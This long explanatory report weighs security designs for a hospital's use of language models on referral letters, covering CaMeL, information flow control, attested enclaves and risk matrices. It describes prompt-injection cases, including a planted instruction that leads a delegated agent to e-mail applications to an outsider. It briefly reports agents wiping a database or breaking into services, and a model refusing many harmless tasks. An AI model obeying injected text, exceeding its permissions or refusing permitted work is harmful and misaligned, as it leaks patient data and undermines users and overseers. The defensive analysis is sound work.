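In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent delegates work to another. Their co-author Shumailov also co-wrote the original CaMeL paper. In their example, a user asks a coordinating agent to send a colleague, Julie, a summary of some job applications. The applications are in a database where somebody has planted an instruction to e-mail them to an outsider.

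The planted text never reaches the coordinating agent's planner. But the coordinating agent's program pastes the summary, including the planted instruction, into a request to a third agent that sends messages. That agent treats the request as coming from its user, so its planner reads the instruction and adds the extra e-mail. All three agents ran CaMeL correctly. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, it is possible in any such hierarchy of agents with a tool that returns untrusted text.

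Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two separate channels, one for instructions and one for data that the receiving planner can't read. They tested it with 949 attack cases per model:

| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
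| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The zeros in the last column are more convincing than zeros from a trained model, because there is also an argument for why untrusted text can't add a step to the plan. That argument doesn't cover false values in the steps already planned, and the tests ran without any policies to catch them.

On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, protecting each agent with CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two models.

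CaMeL completes far fewer tasks when the agent has to learn what to do along the way. Zhang and Lu (2026), in *ATrust*, report that it completed none on AgentDyn, a benchmark in which web pages and messages often contain instructions that the agent needs. Their own system starts by trusting only the user's request, and a small trained model then admits further text if it seems essential to the task. With GPT-4o, this reduced the attack success rate on AgentDyn from 37.80% to 4.37%, and the agent completed more tasks than it did with no defence. But because a model decides what is essential, an attacker could try to write an instruction that looks essential. Nasr and colleagues' results suggest that an attacker would eventually succeed.

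Booking from a referral letter is much more predictable than the tasks in AgentDyn. The steps hardly vary, so the hospital's programmers could write the plan themselves and use a model only to read the letter.

### Following the data

CaMeL is one way to apply information flow control to agents. Agents need this control because a leak can consist of steps that each look harmless. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent following a maintenance guide that tells it to copy a value from a local file into an internet address record. Reading the file and writing the record are both routine, but the value is a secret key and an outsider can read the record.

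The AGATE system checks who authorised an action and where its data came from. Each approval covers one exact request and expires. If a clerk approves sending Mr Shah's letter to his home, that approval doesn't cover sending it anywhere else. If a document claims that somebody has already given approval, AGATE ignores the claim.

AGATE recognises data mainly by matching copied text. As a result, it blocked something in six of eleven harmless file-processing scenarios and missed an attack that rewrote the data first. Missing rewritten data is a serious weakness for a hospital, because a model rewrites text when it summarises a letter.

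*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026), a system from Amazon, does not have to recognise private data, because no process that can read such data may also send it. Every tool also needs a token for each thing it touches, such as a folder or the network, so an injected instruction can change the model's requests but not its permissions. The researchers wrote the system in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs, and proved some but not all of the system's properties. For example, the build process is meant to prevent anyone from forging a token, but they did not prove that it does.

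The hospital couldn't follow that separation completely, because a patient has to receive some information about the appointment. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes two kinds of controlled exception. Declassification permits a specific release of sensitive information, such as sending the date and time to the phone number on the patient's record. Endorsement lets the system treat selected outside data as trusted for one purpose, such as accepting a specialty from a signed referral. Both need care, because the clinic's name might reveal a diagnosis, and a signature shows who sent a letter but not whether its contents are safe.

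### What a low attack rate means

A single percentage can make an agent look safer than it is, because an attacker can try many times. Willison is suspicious of products that claim to stop 95% of attacks, which he calls a failing grade in web security. As calculated earlier for a monitor, a 1% chance of success per attempt gives a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts. At Fable 5's rate of 1.5%, that chance would be 78%.

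A measured rate of zero leaves some doubt too. Peters-Gill and colleagues found no successes in 949 cases, but their margin of error extends to 0.4%. If that were the true rate, there would be a 33% chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeded.

Suppose the hospital expects 10,000 hostile e-mails over the life of the system and wants a 99% chance that none succeeds. The attack success rate would have to be about one in a million. To be 95% confident of a rate that low, testers would have to make roughly three million attempts without a success, and the result would apply only to attacks like the ones they tried.

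A model can also have a low attack success rate for reasons other than resistance. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite let through only 2.1% of attacks, far fewer than the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it also completed only 27.8% of ordinary tasks. A model that can't carry out its user's instructions probably can't carry out an attacker's either. According to Peters-Gill and colleagues, Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks. Since it completed 69.1% of them without CaMeL, many of the refusals must have occurred in runs with CaMeL.

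David C expects attackers to need several tries to refine an attack, and advises organisations to log failed tool calls so that staff can notice the early attempts. The hospital would need someone to read those logs.

### When nobody is attacking

Agents also exceed their scope without any hostile text, as when an agent wiped the database at PocketOS and when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

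Narrow permissions and reversible actions would help in such cases, but a filter for hostile e-mail would not. Eisenach and colleagues let an agent act without asking permission if the system can undo the action or has limited its reach in advance. A second model reviews any other action, which goes to a person if the two models can't find a safer way to do the job.

The hospital could sort design C's actions in the same way. Booking an empty slot is easy to undo. Cancelling an appointment is harder to undo, because another patient may have taken the slot by the time anyone notices. The booking system could hold a cancelled slot for an hour before offering it to someone else, which would make many mistaken cancellations reversible. None of design C's tasks require permission to delete records.

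### The case for relying on a better model

The same table of results also supports those who expect robust models to be enough. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and never against GPT-5.5. A hospital that put CaMeL around GPT-5.5 would have had fewer tasks completed, with no measurable gain in security on that test.

Those who favor placing the model inside the trust boundary can also argue that rules are poor at judging meaning. A rule-based monitor would let through a letter that falsely claims urgency, whereas a good model might notice that the letter describes a mild complaint. Hospitals already rely on clerks whom a clever caller can deceive, without requiring proof that the clerks will never make a mistake.

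Anthropic seems willing to act on such confidence. Willison notes that the company has made "auto mode" the default in Claude Code on several of its plans, and takes this as a sign of how much it trusts the feature. But *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes Claude Code as combining a model's assessment of each action with permission rules and an optional sandbox, so it does not depend entirely on the model's judgement.

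The improvement between models is real, but it was measured with a fixed set of attacks, a method that Nasr and colleagues found misleading. Peters-Gill and colleagues themselves warn against reading GPT-5.5's zero as general robustness, citing a large exercise in which adaptive attackers had some success against every leading model tested. The comparison with clerks is also weaker than it looks. A clerk can't search every patient's record in a minute, as a model might, and a trick that works on one clerk may not work on the next, whereas every copy of a model is likely to have the same weakness.

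Relying on the model is reasonable where a mistake does little harm and somebody can reverse it. Nobody can take back a leaked patient record, so for design C the acceptable rate of leaks is lower than any current test could demonstrate. A better model would still help, partly because it would make the outside limits less inconvenient, giving the hospital less reason to remove them.

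## What attested hardware proves

Restricting an agent's tools doesn't protect data from the company that runs the model. When the hospital sends a referral letter to a hosted model, the provider's machines hold the letter as readable text while the model processes it, and little more than a contract stops an administrator from reading it. An enclave can keep the administrator out, and remote attestation lets the hospital check the enclave before sending anything.

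### A private request, step by step

Suppose design A's provider runs the model in an enclave. A request could then go as follows.

1. The server loads the software into the enclave. The hardware computes a hash of what it loads, which engineers call a measurement.
2. The hospital's software asks for proof and sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
3. The hardware signs the measurement and the nonce with a private key that it keeps secret. The signed statement also contains a public key that the enclave has just created.
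4. The hospital's software checks that the signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer, that the nonce is the one it sent, and that the measurement matches the value it expects. If any check fails, it sends nothing.
5. It encrypts the letter so that only the enclave can open it. The provider's other software can pass the letter along but can't read it.
6. The enclave decrypts the letter, the model writes a summary, and the enclave encrypts the summary before sending it back.

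Leaving out the enclave's public key, the statement in step 3 is

attestation = Sign(private key; Hash(software), nonce)

The nonce prevents the provider from reusing a statement it recorded last month, before it changed the software.

The model's owner may also want to hide the weights from the company that owns the servers. In the design principles of *Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025), the weights arrive encrypted, and a key service checks the attestation before giving the enclave the key.

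A provider can run a genuine enclave and still read every letter a hospital sends. In one arrangement that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the provider's ordinary software decrypts the letter before forwarding it to the enclave, so the enclave protects the model's weights but not the letter. A hospital should therefore ask any provider that advertises an enclave where decryption happens.

### Why both chips need protection

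Large models usually run on a graphics processing unit, or GPU, which can do many calculations at once. The main processor, or CPU, receives the letter, splits it into tokens and sends the work to the GPU. *Mind the Trust Gap*, a 2025 Stanford project by Biderman, Narayan and Ré, explains that the CPU therefore needs an enclave too. An administrator could read the letter in the CPU's memory if the hospital checked only the GPU, and might read it in the GPU or on the connection between them if the hospital checked only the CPU.

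*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how confidential computing works on NVIDIA's B200 chip. The system encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPU, and between GPUs when a model needs several. The GPU releases the keys for a session only after the attestations pass.

Engineers can also attach a GPU without these features to the CPU's enclave and block all other software from reaching it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this "is not airtight", partly because data travels to the GPU unencrypted.

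### Who can check what

The program inside the enclave can read both the letter and the weights, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic want every party to be able to inspect its source code. They add that inspection isn't enough, because the running program may differ from the published source. To address this, they prefer a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the source gets exactly the same file. The hospital, or an auditor it trusts, could then work out the expected measurement independently. If the model's owner and the cloud provider showed the source only to each other, the hospital would have to trust them both.

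NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* requires less openness. The companies agree on signed software, permitted network connections, logging rules and the conditions for releasing keys, usually without reading one another's code. A key-release authority enforces the conditions. The company operating the machines must keep them running but can't see the weights or the enclave's memory. NVIDIA accepts that a source review or outside audit may still be appropriate when the software handles customers' data, as it would for the hospital.

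Biderman and colleagues built a prototype in which the customer's own computer checks both chips and compares the measurement with a value that the researchers published. But the demonstration ran on top of closed-source software in Microsoft's Azure cloud, so its users still had to trust Azure.

| | Pattern Labs and Anthropic | NVIDIA | Biderman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of design | Principles | Reference design | Research prototype |
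| Who checks the attestation | The key service, and the customer if it wants its data kept private | The key-release authority | The customer's computer |
| What the customer can inspect | The source code, if it is open | The agreed rules and signed software, sometimes the source | The measurement, but not all the software behind it |
| Whom the customer must still trust | The chip makers, and the cloud provider for sound hardware | The chip makers, the key-release authority and the application's developers | The chip makers and Azure |

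Hiding the weights could also help customers who want to keep their data on site. A developer could install a closed model on the hospital's server without revealing the weights, so the hospital could use one of the best closed models while keeping its letters in the building. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list this as a possible use, although their paper describes principles rather than a product. The hospital could confirm that the weights file had not changed, but it couldn't scan the file for a backdoor.

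### How much slower it is

Estimates of the slowdown range from almost nothing to more than a third. Besides the Stanford project and the B200 study, *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports a useful test. Wang, Waqas and Smith, who all work at Mozilla, ran two models on a rented server with Intel's enclave technology and one H100, an older NVIDIA chip.

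| Test | Hardware | Model | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biderman and colleagues | One H100 | 3 billion parameters | 22% |
| Biderman and colleagues | One H100 | 32 billion parameters | 0.3% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Mistral-7B | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion parameters | About 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion parameters | About 3% |

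Wang and colleagues report larger gaps than the table, 17.7% and 21.1%, because they divide the difference by the slower speed instead of the normal speed.

Much of the disagreement may come from software settings. The enclave barely affects the GPU's calculations, but the CPU takes longer to submit each job to the GPU. Asad and Grunseid measured this delay with a small program that imitated a model generating text. Submitting one job took 15.7 microseconds with protection and 3.5 without, and each step of generation needed about 181 jobs. A step took 6,358 microseconds with protection and 2,644 without. When the program combined all the jobs into a single submission, a step took 2,589 microseconds with protection and 2,500 without.

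The serving program SGLang lost 35 to 39% of its speed on a single B200 in one of its ordinary modes. After the researchers combined the jobs and patched the software, the loss fell below 1%. Both researchers work at Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits if customers believe that protection slows software very little, so independent confirmation would help. Wang and colleagues didn't trace the causes of the slowdown they measured, so we can't tell whether better settings would have reduced it.

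The studies also disagree about how the slowdown changes with batch size, the number of requests the GPU handles together. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a loss of 4 to 8% on H100s and found that it shrank as batches and inputs grew. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same pattern on the newer H200. But Biderman and colleagues found that the slowdown rose significantly with batches of 32 or more.

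The hospital could tolerate even the worse results. In the Mozilla test, requests took 21 to 27% longer on average, so a summary that normally takes ten seconds would take less than 13. The Stanford prototype also needed two to six seconds for attestation at the start of each conversation. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15 to 25% more capacity on similar machines and testing with the organisation's own requests.

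### Leaks through the model's answers

A correctly attested model can still reveal secrets in its answers. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, by Duddu and He, measures this leakage and tries to reduce it. It builds on Shumailov and colleagues' proposal to use a model as a trusted third party, but allows free-text answers.

In the first of three tasks, one person supplies a private document and others ask questions about it. Certain details, such as names and places, must stay secret. The system has two protections besides the enclave.

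- Extra training teaches the model to withhold the details. During this training, the researchers deliberately disturb the model's internal activity in the ways most likely to cause a leak, and reward it for keeping the secret anyway.
- A second model reads each answer before release. If it finds a leak, it rewrites the answer without the secret.

Duddu and He tested three models on an H100 with questions designed to extract the secrets. The table shows the share of answers that revealed secret information, either directly or in paraphrase.

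| Model | Enclave only | With extra training | With training and the second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 100% | 20% | 3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 12% | 1% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 59% | 21% | 2% |

In the first column, the enclave kept the operator out as intended, but the model revealed the secrets to anyone who asked in the right way. If a drug company could question a model about a patient's record, the hospital would need protections like these as well as an enclave.

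The low figures in the last column may be too optimistic. The test counted only leaks of details that an automatic detector had marked as secret, so Duddu and He accept that their figures are a lower bound. They also used Qwen3-8B both to check answers before release and to judge afterwards whether those answers leaked secrets. A hint too subtle for Qwen3-8B could pass both checks. A text search for the secrets also found leaks in only about 1% of answers, but it can't detect paraphrases.

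The protections had little effect on answer quality in this task. In another, where the system had to find what several private collections had in common, Gemma's score fell from 0.78 to 0.64 out of 1.

Most of the added time came from the second model. Producing an answer took two to three seconds, checking it took 8.6 seconds, and rewriting it took 29.4 seconds. Hashing the weights took about a minute but was only done once, and signing statements added at most 0.13% in this task. Duddu and He, citing Wang and colleagues among others, put the slowdown from the enclave at under 7%, although the Mozilla figures are clearly higher.

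The third task was searching a private database. The server's operator can't read records inside the enclave, but may be able to see which ones the program opens. If the program opened one patient's file whenever a certain consultant asked a question, the operator could learn something from that pattern alone. The system avoids this by reading every record in the same order for every search. This reduced an observer's chance of guessing a relevant record from 63% to 5%. But the time needed grows with the number of records, and Duddu and He consider the method prohibitively slow above 100,000, so a large hospital couldn't search all its patients' records this way.

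### Attacks by someone with the hardware

Enclaves encrypt memory, but on current Intel and AMD server chips the encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An attacker who can watch the memory may be able to build a dictionary that matches ciphertext to the original data.

Researchers published three physical attacks on enclaves in 2025. WireTap used such a dictionary, while Battering RAM redirected memory addresses so that the attacker could read and change protected data. According to SecurityWeek, both worked only on DDR4, an older type of memory. TEE.fail, the attack that led to the dispute over physical access, worked on the newer DDR5.

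The most serious consequence is the theft of attestation keys. The forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* says the TEE.fail researchers forged an attestation with nonsensical measurements that still passed at Intel's highest trust level. The attack also defeats NVIDIA's GPU attestation, which relies on the CPU's enclave.

An attacker may not need to enter the provider's building. They could buy a server of the right kind, extract its key at home and use that key to make an ordinary computer look like an enclave. They would still have to divert the hospital's requests to that computer, but the hospital could not detect the fake from the signature alone.

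Intel's partial answer is that a platform's owner can use certificates to show which machines it controls. The hospital could then refuse any machine that didn't belong to its provider. This would help against the stranger with a server at home, but not against the provider, which has physical access to its own machines.

The chip makers have not promised a complete fix. Intel said it would not issue a CVE, an entry in the public register of security flaws, for the first two attacks. It pointed to a stronger memory-protection mode on some newer processors, which can help against attacks like Battering RAM. SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD intended to issue mitigations for TEE.fail. According to the forum post, Intel can't fix its memory encryption by updating the processor's built-in code, so a complete fix would probably require new hardware.

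### Attacks from the same machine

A provider can also learn about protected data without opening the server. In a side-channel attack, someone infers a secret from effects they are allowed to observe, such as how long a task takes. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds to researchers from the University of California San Diego, the German research centre CISPA and Google, who claim that a malicious cloud host can infer sensitive data from Intel's enclaves by watching how programs use shared parts of the processor.

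Intel says developers can mitigate the attack by following its guidance on writing software for enclaves. The hospital would therefore depend on whoever wrote the program that runs the model, and a valid attestation wouldn't show whether they had followed the guidance. The hospital would have to ask them or pay somebody to check.

An answer's length can also leak information, because longer answers take longer to generate. If the hospital asked which of a patient's conditions might make surgery dangerous, a long delay could suggest a long list. To hide the length, Duddu and He make the model generate the same number of tokens every time and remove the padding afterwards. They leave other side channels to the people who maintain the enclave.

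### What a valid measurement leaves open

Someone has to remove old versions of the enclave program from the list of approved measurements promptly when researchers find flaws in them, because those versions will still produce genuine attestations. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker could start an old version and use its flaw to reach decrypted data. An organisation that set up its checks two years ago may have nobody assigned to update the list.

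The approved program may also do things the hospital would not want. NVIDIA says its design doesn't protect against an application that logs its customers' data, flaws in the program that runs the model, or a dishonest administrator at the key-release authority. An enclave running a program that copies every letter into a log would still produce a valid attestation. The hospital can rule this out only if it, or someone it trusts, has read the program's source code.

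Even someone who has read that source learns very little about what the model will write. A valid attestation shows only which model is running, as with the tampered model that wrongly marked letters as routine.

### When the cost is worth paying

Attestation is worth considering if the hospital is mainly worried about the provider's staff, an intruder in the server's operating system or another customer on the same hardware, rather than hostile content or the model itself.

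A provider that never sees the letters in readable form has no readable copies to hand over under a court order. A court might be able to make the provider run different software that keeps copies, but this would change the measurement, and the hospital's software would stop sending letters. That protection fails if the provider tells the hospital which measurements to expect.

Design A has the strongest case for an enclave, because the hospital has no other technical way to keep the provider from reading letters that a hosted model has to process. The slowdown is modest and the hospital processes few letters. The larger burden is probably expertise, since someone has to judge the software, maintain the list of measurements and decide what to do when a check fails. If the hospital can't pay for that expertise in-house, it could use an outside auditor. If nobody independent checks the measurements,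 the enclave adds much less protection beyond the contract.

Design B gains less from an enclave because the hospital already controls the machine. The enclave would mainly protect the letters from the hospital's own administrators and from intruders who gain administrator access. An enclave also slows fine-tuning more than it slows running a model. Asad and Grunseid measured a slowdown of 10 to 13% when training on eight B200s.

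In design C, records leave the enclave whenever the agent sends their contents to another system. The booking system and the e-mail server would need their own protection, and the agent could still send a record to the wrong person through an encrypted connection.

A hospital with only a few hundred letters a day might not need a GPU. Chrapek and colleagues ran versions of Meta's Llama 2 with up to 70 billion parameters entirely in CPU enclaves, and found that CPU enclaves can be cheaper or more secure than GPU enclaves. They would probably be slower, but the hospital only needs each summary to be ready before the clinician arrives.

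## Combining the answers into a decision

Someone has to decide which of the hospital's answers about data, adversaries, retention, origin, tools and hardware rule a design out, and what the model may do in any design that remains. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL), an American nuclear weapons laboratory, has a guide to such decisions for employees who want to download a language model and run it themselves.

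### The Livermore guide

At LLNL, employees should try two managed services before running a model themselves. One gives access to commercial models, but nobody may use it for personal or classified data. The other runs open-weight models on the laboratory's own machines, in separate zones for data of different classifications. An employee who needs something that neither service offers can download a model, but must keep checking that the laboratory still approves it.

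The guide itself has eight steps.

| Step | What the employee has to establish |
|---|---|
| 0 | What the model is for, where it will run, who will use it, which data it will receive and what it will connect to |
| 1 | The exact version, source, licence and files, and any special settings |
| 2 | Where the model comes from, and whether any rules restrict it |
| 3 | Whether the download contains anything that could run code |
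| 4 | Where the training data came from, and whether they include output from banned models |
| 5 | Whether the licence allows the intended use |
| 6 | Whether other people will use the running model |
| 7 | Whether the model will use tools or retrieval |

Step 2 contains a hard stop, an answer that settles the decision regardless of the others. The US Department of Energy, which owns the laboratory, bans products by the Chinese developer DeepSeek from its equipment and from any device that can reach its network. The ban includes open weights, so an employee who ran a DeepSeek model offline, on public data and from a safe file, would still break the rule.

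Most of the other steps leave room for judgement. In step 3, LLNL rates the safetensors format as low risk, as long as the software isn't set to load extra code with it. Files in GGUF, a common format for compressed models, need inspection because they include content that the software interprets. PyTorch's `.pt` files are high risk because they use pickle, which can run code when the file is loaded. Employees should also run the model in a sandbox without outbound internet access.

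Step 7 also calls for tools to have only the permissions they need, with read-only access by default, short-lived credentials, and a person approving anything destructive. According to the guide, a tool runs on its own server, wherever the model is, so a local model can still send data elsewhere. For retrieval, employees have to trace the data from the original documents through the index to the prompt and the logs.

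Every step except step 1 tells employees when to consult a security officer or, in some cases, a specialist team. If they can't tell what a file will execute, or where the training data came from, they stop and ask. A physicist can therefore use the guide without being an expert on malicious files. But the guide has no criteria for the officer's decision, so a hospital that copied it would have to write its own, which is the hardest part.

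The guide also has no explicit question about memorisation or attestation. Employees check whether the licence permits fine-tuning, but not what the fine-tuned model might have memorised, and the guide covers retention only for shared models. Design B could therefore pass every written question and still make patients' letters accessible to the wrong staff, unless the officer reviewing the shared model thought of that risk. Leaving out attestation is easier to defend, since the laboratory controls its own machines.

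### OWASP's decision tree

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for software developers, covers memorisation better in the *AI Security Overview* of its AI Exchange. The overview works through a system's threats with questions such as who trains the model, who runs it and whether it can trigger actions. An organisation that trains a model on sensitive data has to consider whether the model's answers could disclose that data and whether an attacker could reconstruct it. It needs to worry about membership inference only if a person's presence in the training data is itself revealing, as it would be if the data were letters to an HIV clinic.

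The questions are also meant to shorten the list of threats. The OWASP AI Exchange considers prompt injection theoretical, and says an organisation needn't address it, if the organisation is concerned only about leakage and its agent can't send data to an attacker. That reasoning wouldn't apply to design C even if it couldn't send data out, because malicious instructions in a letter could still cause it to cancel someone's operation.

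When a supplier won't explain its protections, OWASP lets the customer accept the risk, add its own protections or avoid the supplier. LLNL's employees, by contrast, can't accept a risk on their own authority. LLNL's stricter rule seems better for the hospital, since a manager with a deadline could otherwise accept a risk that nobody had examined. Neither framework's list of questions includes attestation. For a hosted model, OWASP relies mainly on choosing a trustworthy supplier and reviewing its security.

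### An assembled procedure

No published framework appears to cover everything the hospital needs to know, so the hospital has to assemble its own procedure. The one below combines these two frameworks with the standards and research on each question, but nobody has tested the combination as a whole.

1. Is a model needed? The hospital stops here if an electronic form or ordinary software would do the job.
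2. Where do the data go? Staff draw every path in and out, and write down the items in LLNL's step 0. They stop if nobody can complete the drawing.
3. How critical are the data? Staff use the FIPS 199 ratings, and rate what the model can change as well as what it can read. A legal ban is a hard stop. The OWASP AI Exchange's *General controls* gives the example of social scoring, which the EU's AI Act prohibits.
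4. Which adversaries matter? The hospital stops if it considers one of them serious and has no safeguard that works against it.
5. What remains afterwards? Staff check the weights, the provider's storage and the hospital's own. For local models, *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) adds the questions of how long prompts stay recoverable in memory, whether the surrounding software saves them to disk and whether it keeps users' sessions apart. The hospital stops if people could retrieve data they have no right to see.
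6. Where did the model come from? A banned model is a hard stop, and so is a file that runs code nobody has reviewed.
7. What can its tools reach? Natanzi and Tang call a system's power to act outside the chat window the most important question, and find that it often predicts risk better than the size of the model. The hospital stops if a stranger's text could cause a disclosure or an irreversible action, with nothing outside the model to prevent it.
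8. Does the hardware have to prove anything? It does if the hospital distrusts whoever operates the machine. The hospital then stops unless it can check an attestation.

"We don't know" counts as a stop until somebody finds out. A stop applies only to the current design, so the hospital can change the design and go through the questions again. It should also repeat the questions when it changes the model, adds a tool or renews a contract.

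### Four outcomes

A design that has been through the questions can end in one of four ways.

- Keep the model out. It receives no sensitive data, and nothing important depends on it.
- Let it read, with no way to send data out. Its answers go only to people who may see the source, on a screen that loads no outside pictures, and those people can compare the answer with the source. If the model is hosted, its provider still receives the data, and the hospital has to accept that separately.
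- Let it act through a reference monitor. The model proposes actions, and fixed rules outside it decide which ones happen.
- Rely on it in a constrained, attested environment. The model keeps nothing, can give only a few possible answers, and its answer takes effect without anyone checking it.

Two recent papers support putting the rules for actions outside the model. The system in *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) ranks text by its source, much as OpenAI's instruction hierarchy does, but a fixed rule outside the model determines which sources may direct an action, so a hostile web page can influence what the model writes without controlling what the system does. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) also recommends deterministic checks before any action with serious consequences. The hospital would also want a record of what the monitor allowed and refused, and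 the OWASP AI Exchange's *Input threats* recommends storing that record where the agent can't alter it.

Relying on the model is the hardest outcome to justify. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* advises against making a model the sole judge in consequential decisions, because the material under review can contain instructions. Neither a fixed list of answers nor attestation prevents this.

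Suppose the hospital let a model mark letters "urgent" or "routine". If 5,000 letters a year were urgent and the model marked 0.5% of them "routine", 25 urgent letters a year would go into the routine pile, whether or not the hardware was attested. The hospital might tolerate this if a clinician read the routine pile within two days, but not if those patients waited three months.

### When good answers outvote a fatal one

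Many organisations would combine the answers into a score instead. Suppose the hospital marks each design from 0 to 10 (safest) on four questions and multiplies each mark by a weight. The numbers in this table are invented. Design C runs a carefully vetted model on attested machines in the hospital, but a stranger's e-mail can make the model send out a patient's record.

| Question | Weight | Design A | Design C |
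|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | 25% | 6 | 9 |
| Origin | 25% | 6 | 9 |
| Tools | 30% | 10 | 1 |
| Hardware | 20% | 3 | 10 |
| Weighted total | | 6.6 | 6.8 |

If the pass mark is 6, both designs pass, and the one that leaks records scores higher. Under the procedure above, design C fails at the question about tools, regardless of its excellent hardware.

Raising the pass mark doesn't solve the problem. If a design scores 0 on a question with weight w and 10 on everything else, its total is

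10 × (1 − w)

For hardware, which has a weight of 20%, the total is 8. The hospital would therefore need a pass mark above 8 to reject every design that gets the worst possible answer on any question. A design that scored 8 on all four questions would then fail, even though nothing was seriously wrong with it.

Some frameworks multiply the scores. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment (CBRA) for AI Systems* (2025), from an industry body for cloud security, uses this formula:

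risk = criticality × autonomy × permission × impact

Each factor is scored 1, 2 or 3, and a higher total is worse. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Calibrating AI Controls to Real Risk* (2025) presents it as an advantage that a small improvement in one factor can greatly reduce the total.

Multiplying the scores can be misleading. The hospital might rate design C as 2 for criticality, because clerks could take over the bookings, and 3 for each of the other three factors, which gives 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 54. If a clerk then has to approve every booking, autonomy falls to 1 and the product falls to 18. The risk appears to have fallen by two thirds, but a hostile e-mail can still make the agent search the records and hide one in a picture's web address, because the clerk approves only bookings.

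The Cloud Security Alliance does tell organisations to keep the four separate scores, which would show that permission and impact were still at 3. It also excludes "unacceptable" uses, such as those that violate fundamental rights, before any scoring. The scoring needs more work because the paper describes a five-point scale but defines only three levels, and doesn't give the totals that separate low, medium and high risk. It also prints a total of 48 for an example whose scores multiply to 54.

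A more basic objection to this arithmetic is that "low", "medium" and "high" only put things in order, so adding or multiplying them has no defined meaning (Krisper, 2021, *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*). For example, one tool might be rated high on one factor and low on another, while a second tool is rated medium on both. If the levels are numbered 1, 2 and 3 and the ratings are multiplied, the first tool scores 3 and the second scores 4. If the levels are numbered 1, 2 and 5, the first tool scores 5 and the second still scores 4, so the first now appears riskier. The ratings are the same in both cases, and they give the hospital no basis for choosing one set of numbers over the other.

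### Cox on risk matrices

Hospitals often avoid the arithmetic by using a risk matrix, a table of likelihood against severity with cells coloured from green (acceptable) to red (unacceptable). Cox's mathematical analysis, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. It can also give very different risks the same rating, or rate the smaller of two risks higher.

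Krisper describes one of Cox's examples, which applies the risk matrix from an American military standard to two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. The matrix gives the weekly leak the higher rating because each spill is worse, but the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much. For the same reason, an agent's frequent small leaks, such as one diagnosis revealed in every hundred appointment reminders, could get a lower rating than a rare large breach.

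Matrices do worst when severe events are rare and mild ones are common, which is the usual pattern in a well-run hospital. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain Cox's argument with a matrix of two rows and two columns. Frequency and severity both run from 0 to 1, risk is one multiplied by the other, and every hazard lies on the line

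frequency = z − severity

Suppose each hazard's severity and frequency add up to 0.75, its risk is their product, and the matrix counts anything above 0.5 as high. A hazard with a severity of 0.6 and a frequency of 0.15 has a risk of 0.09, and the matrix rates it medium because its severity is high and its frequency is low. A hazard with 0.375 for both has a risk of about 0.14, but the matrix rates it low. Every medium hazard among these hazards is a smaller risk than every low one, so a manager would do better to prioritize them at random than to follow the matrix.

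Vatanpour and colleagues then looked for the problem in twelve infection hazards from blood transfusions in Canada, using severity and frequency levels adapted from Britain's National Health Service. The hazards fitted Cox's description, since the more severe ones were much rarer. The low category covered risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. But the matrix ranked none of the real hazards in the wrong order, and the researchers had to generate extra data points to make it do so. They conclude that matrices can inform a decision but shouldn't drive it.

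A hospital could try to design a better matrix. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains three conditions that Cox set for a sensible one:

- every risk in a red cell is greater than every risk in a green cell;
- a small increase in likelihood and severity can't turn green directly into red;
- as far as possible, equal risks get the same colour if that colour is red or green.

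Only one colouring of a three-by-three matrix with three colours meets all of these conditions. In that colouring, the left column and bottom row are green, the top right cell is red, and the other three cells are yellow. According to JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, most of the papers in one review contained inconsistently coloured matrices, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones.

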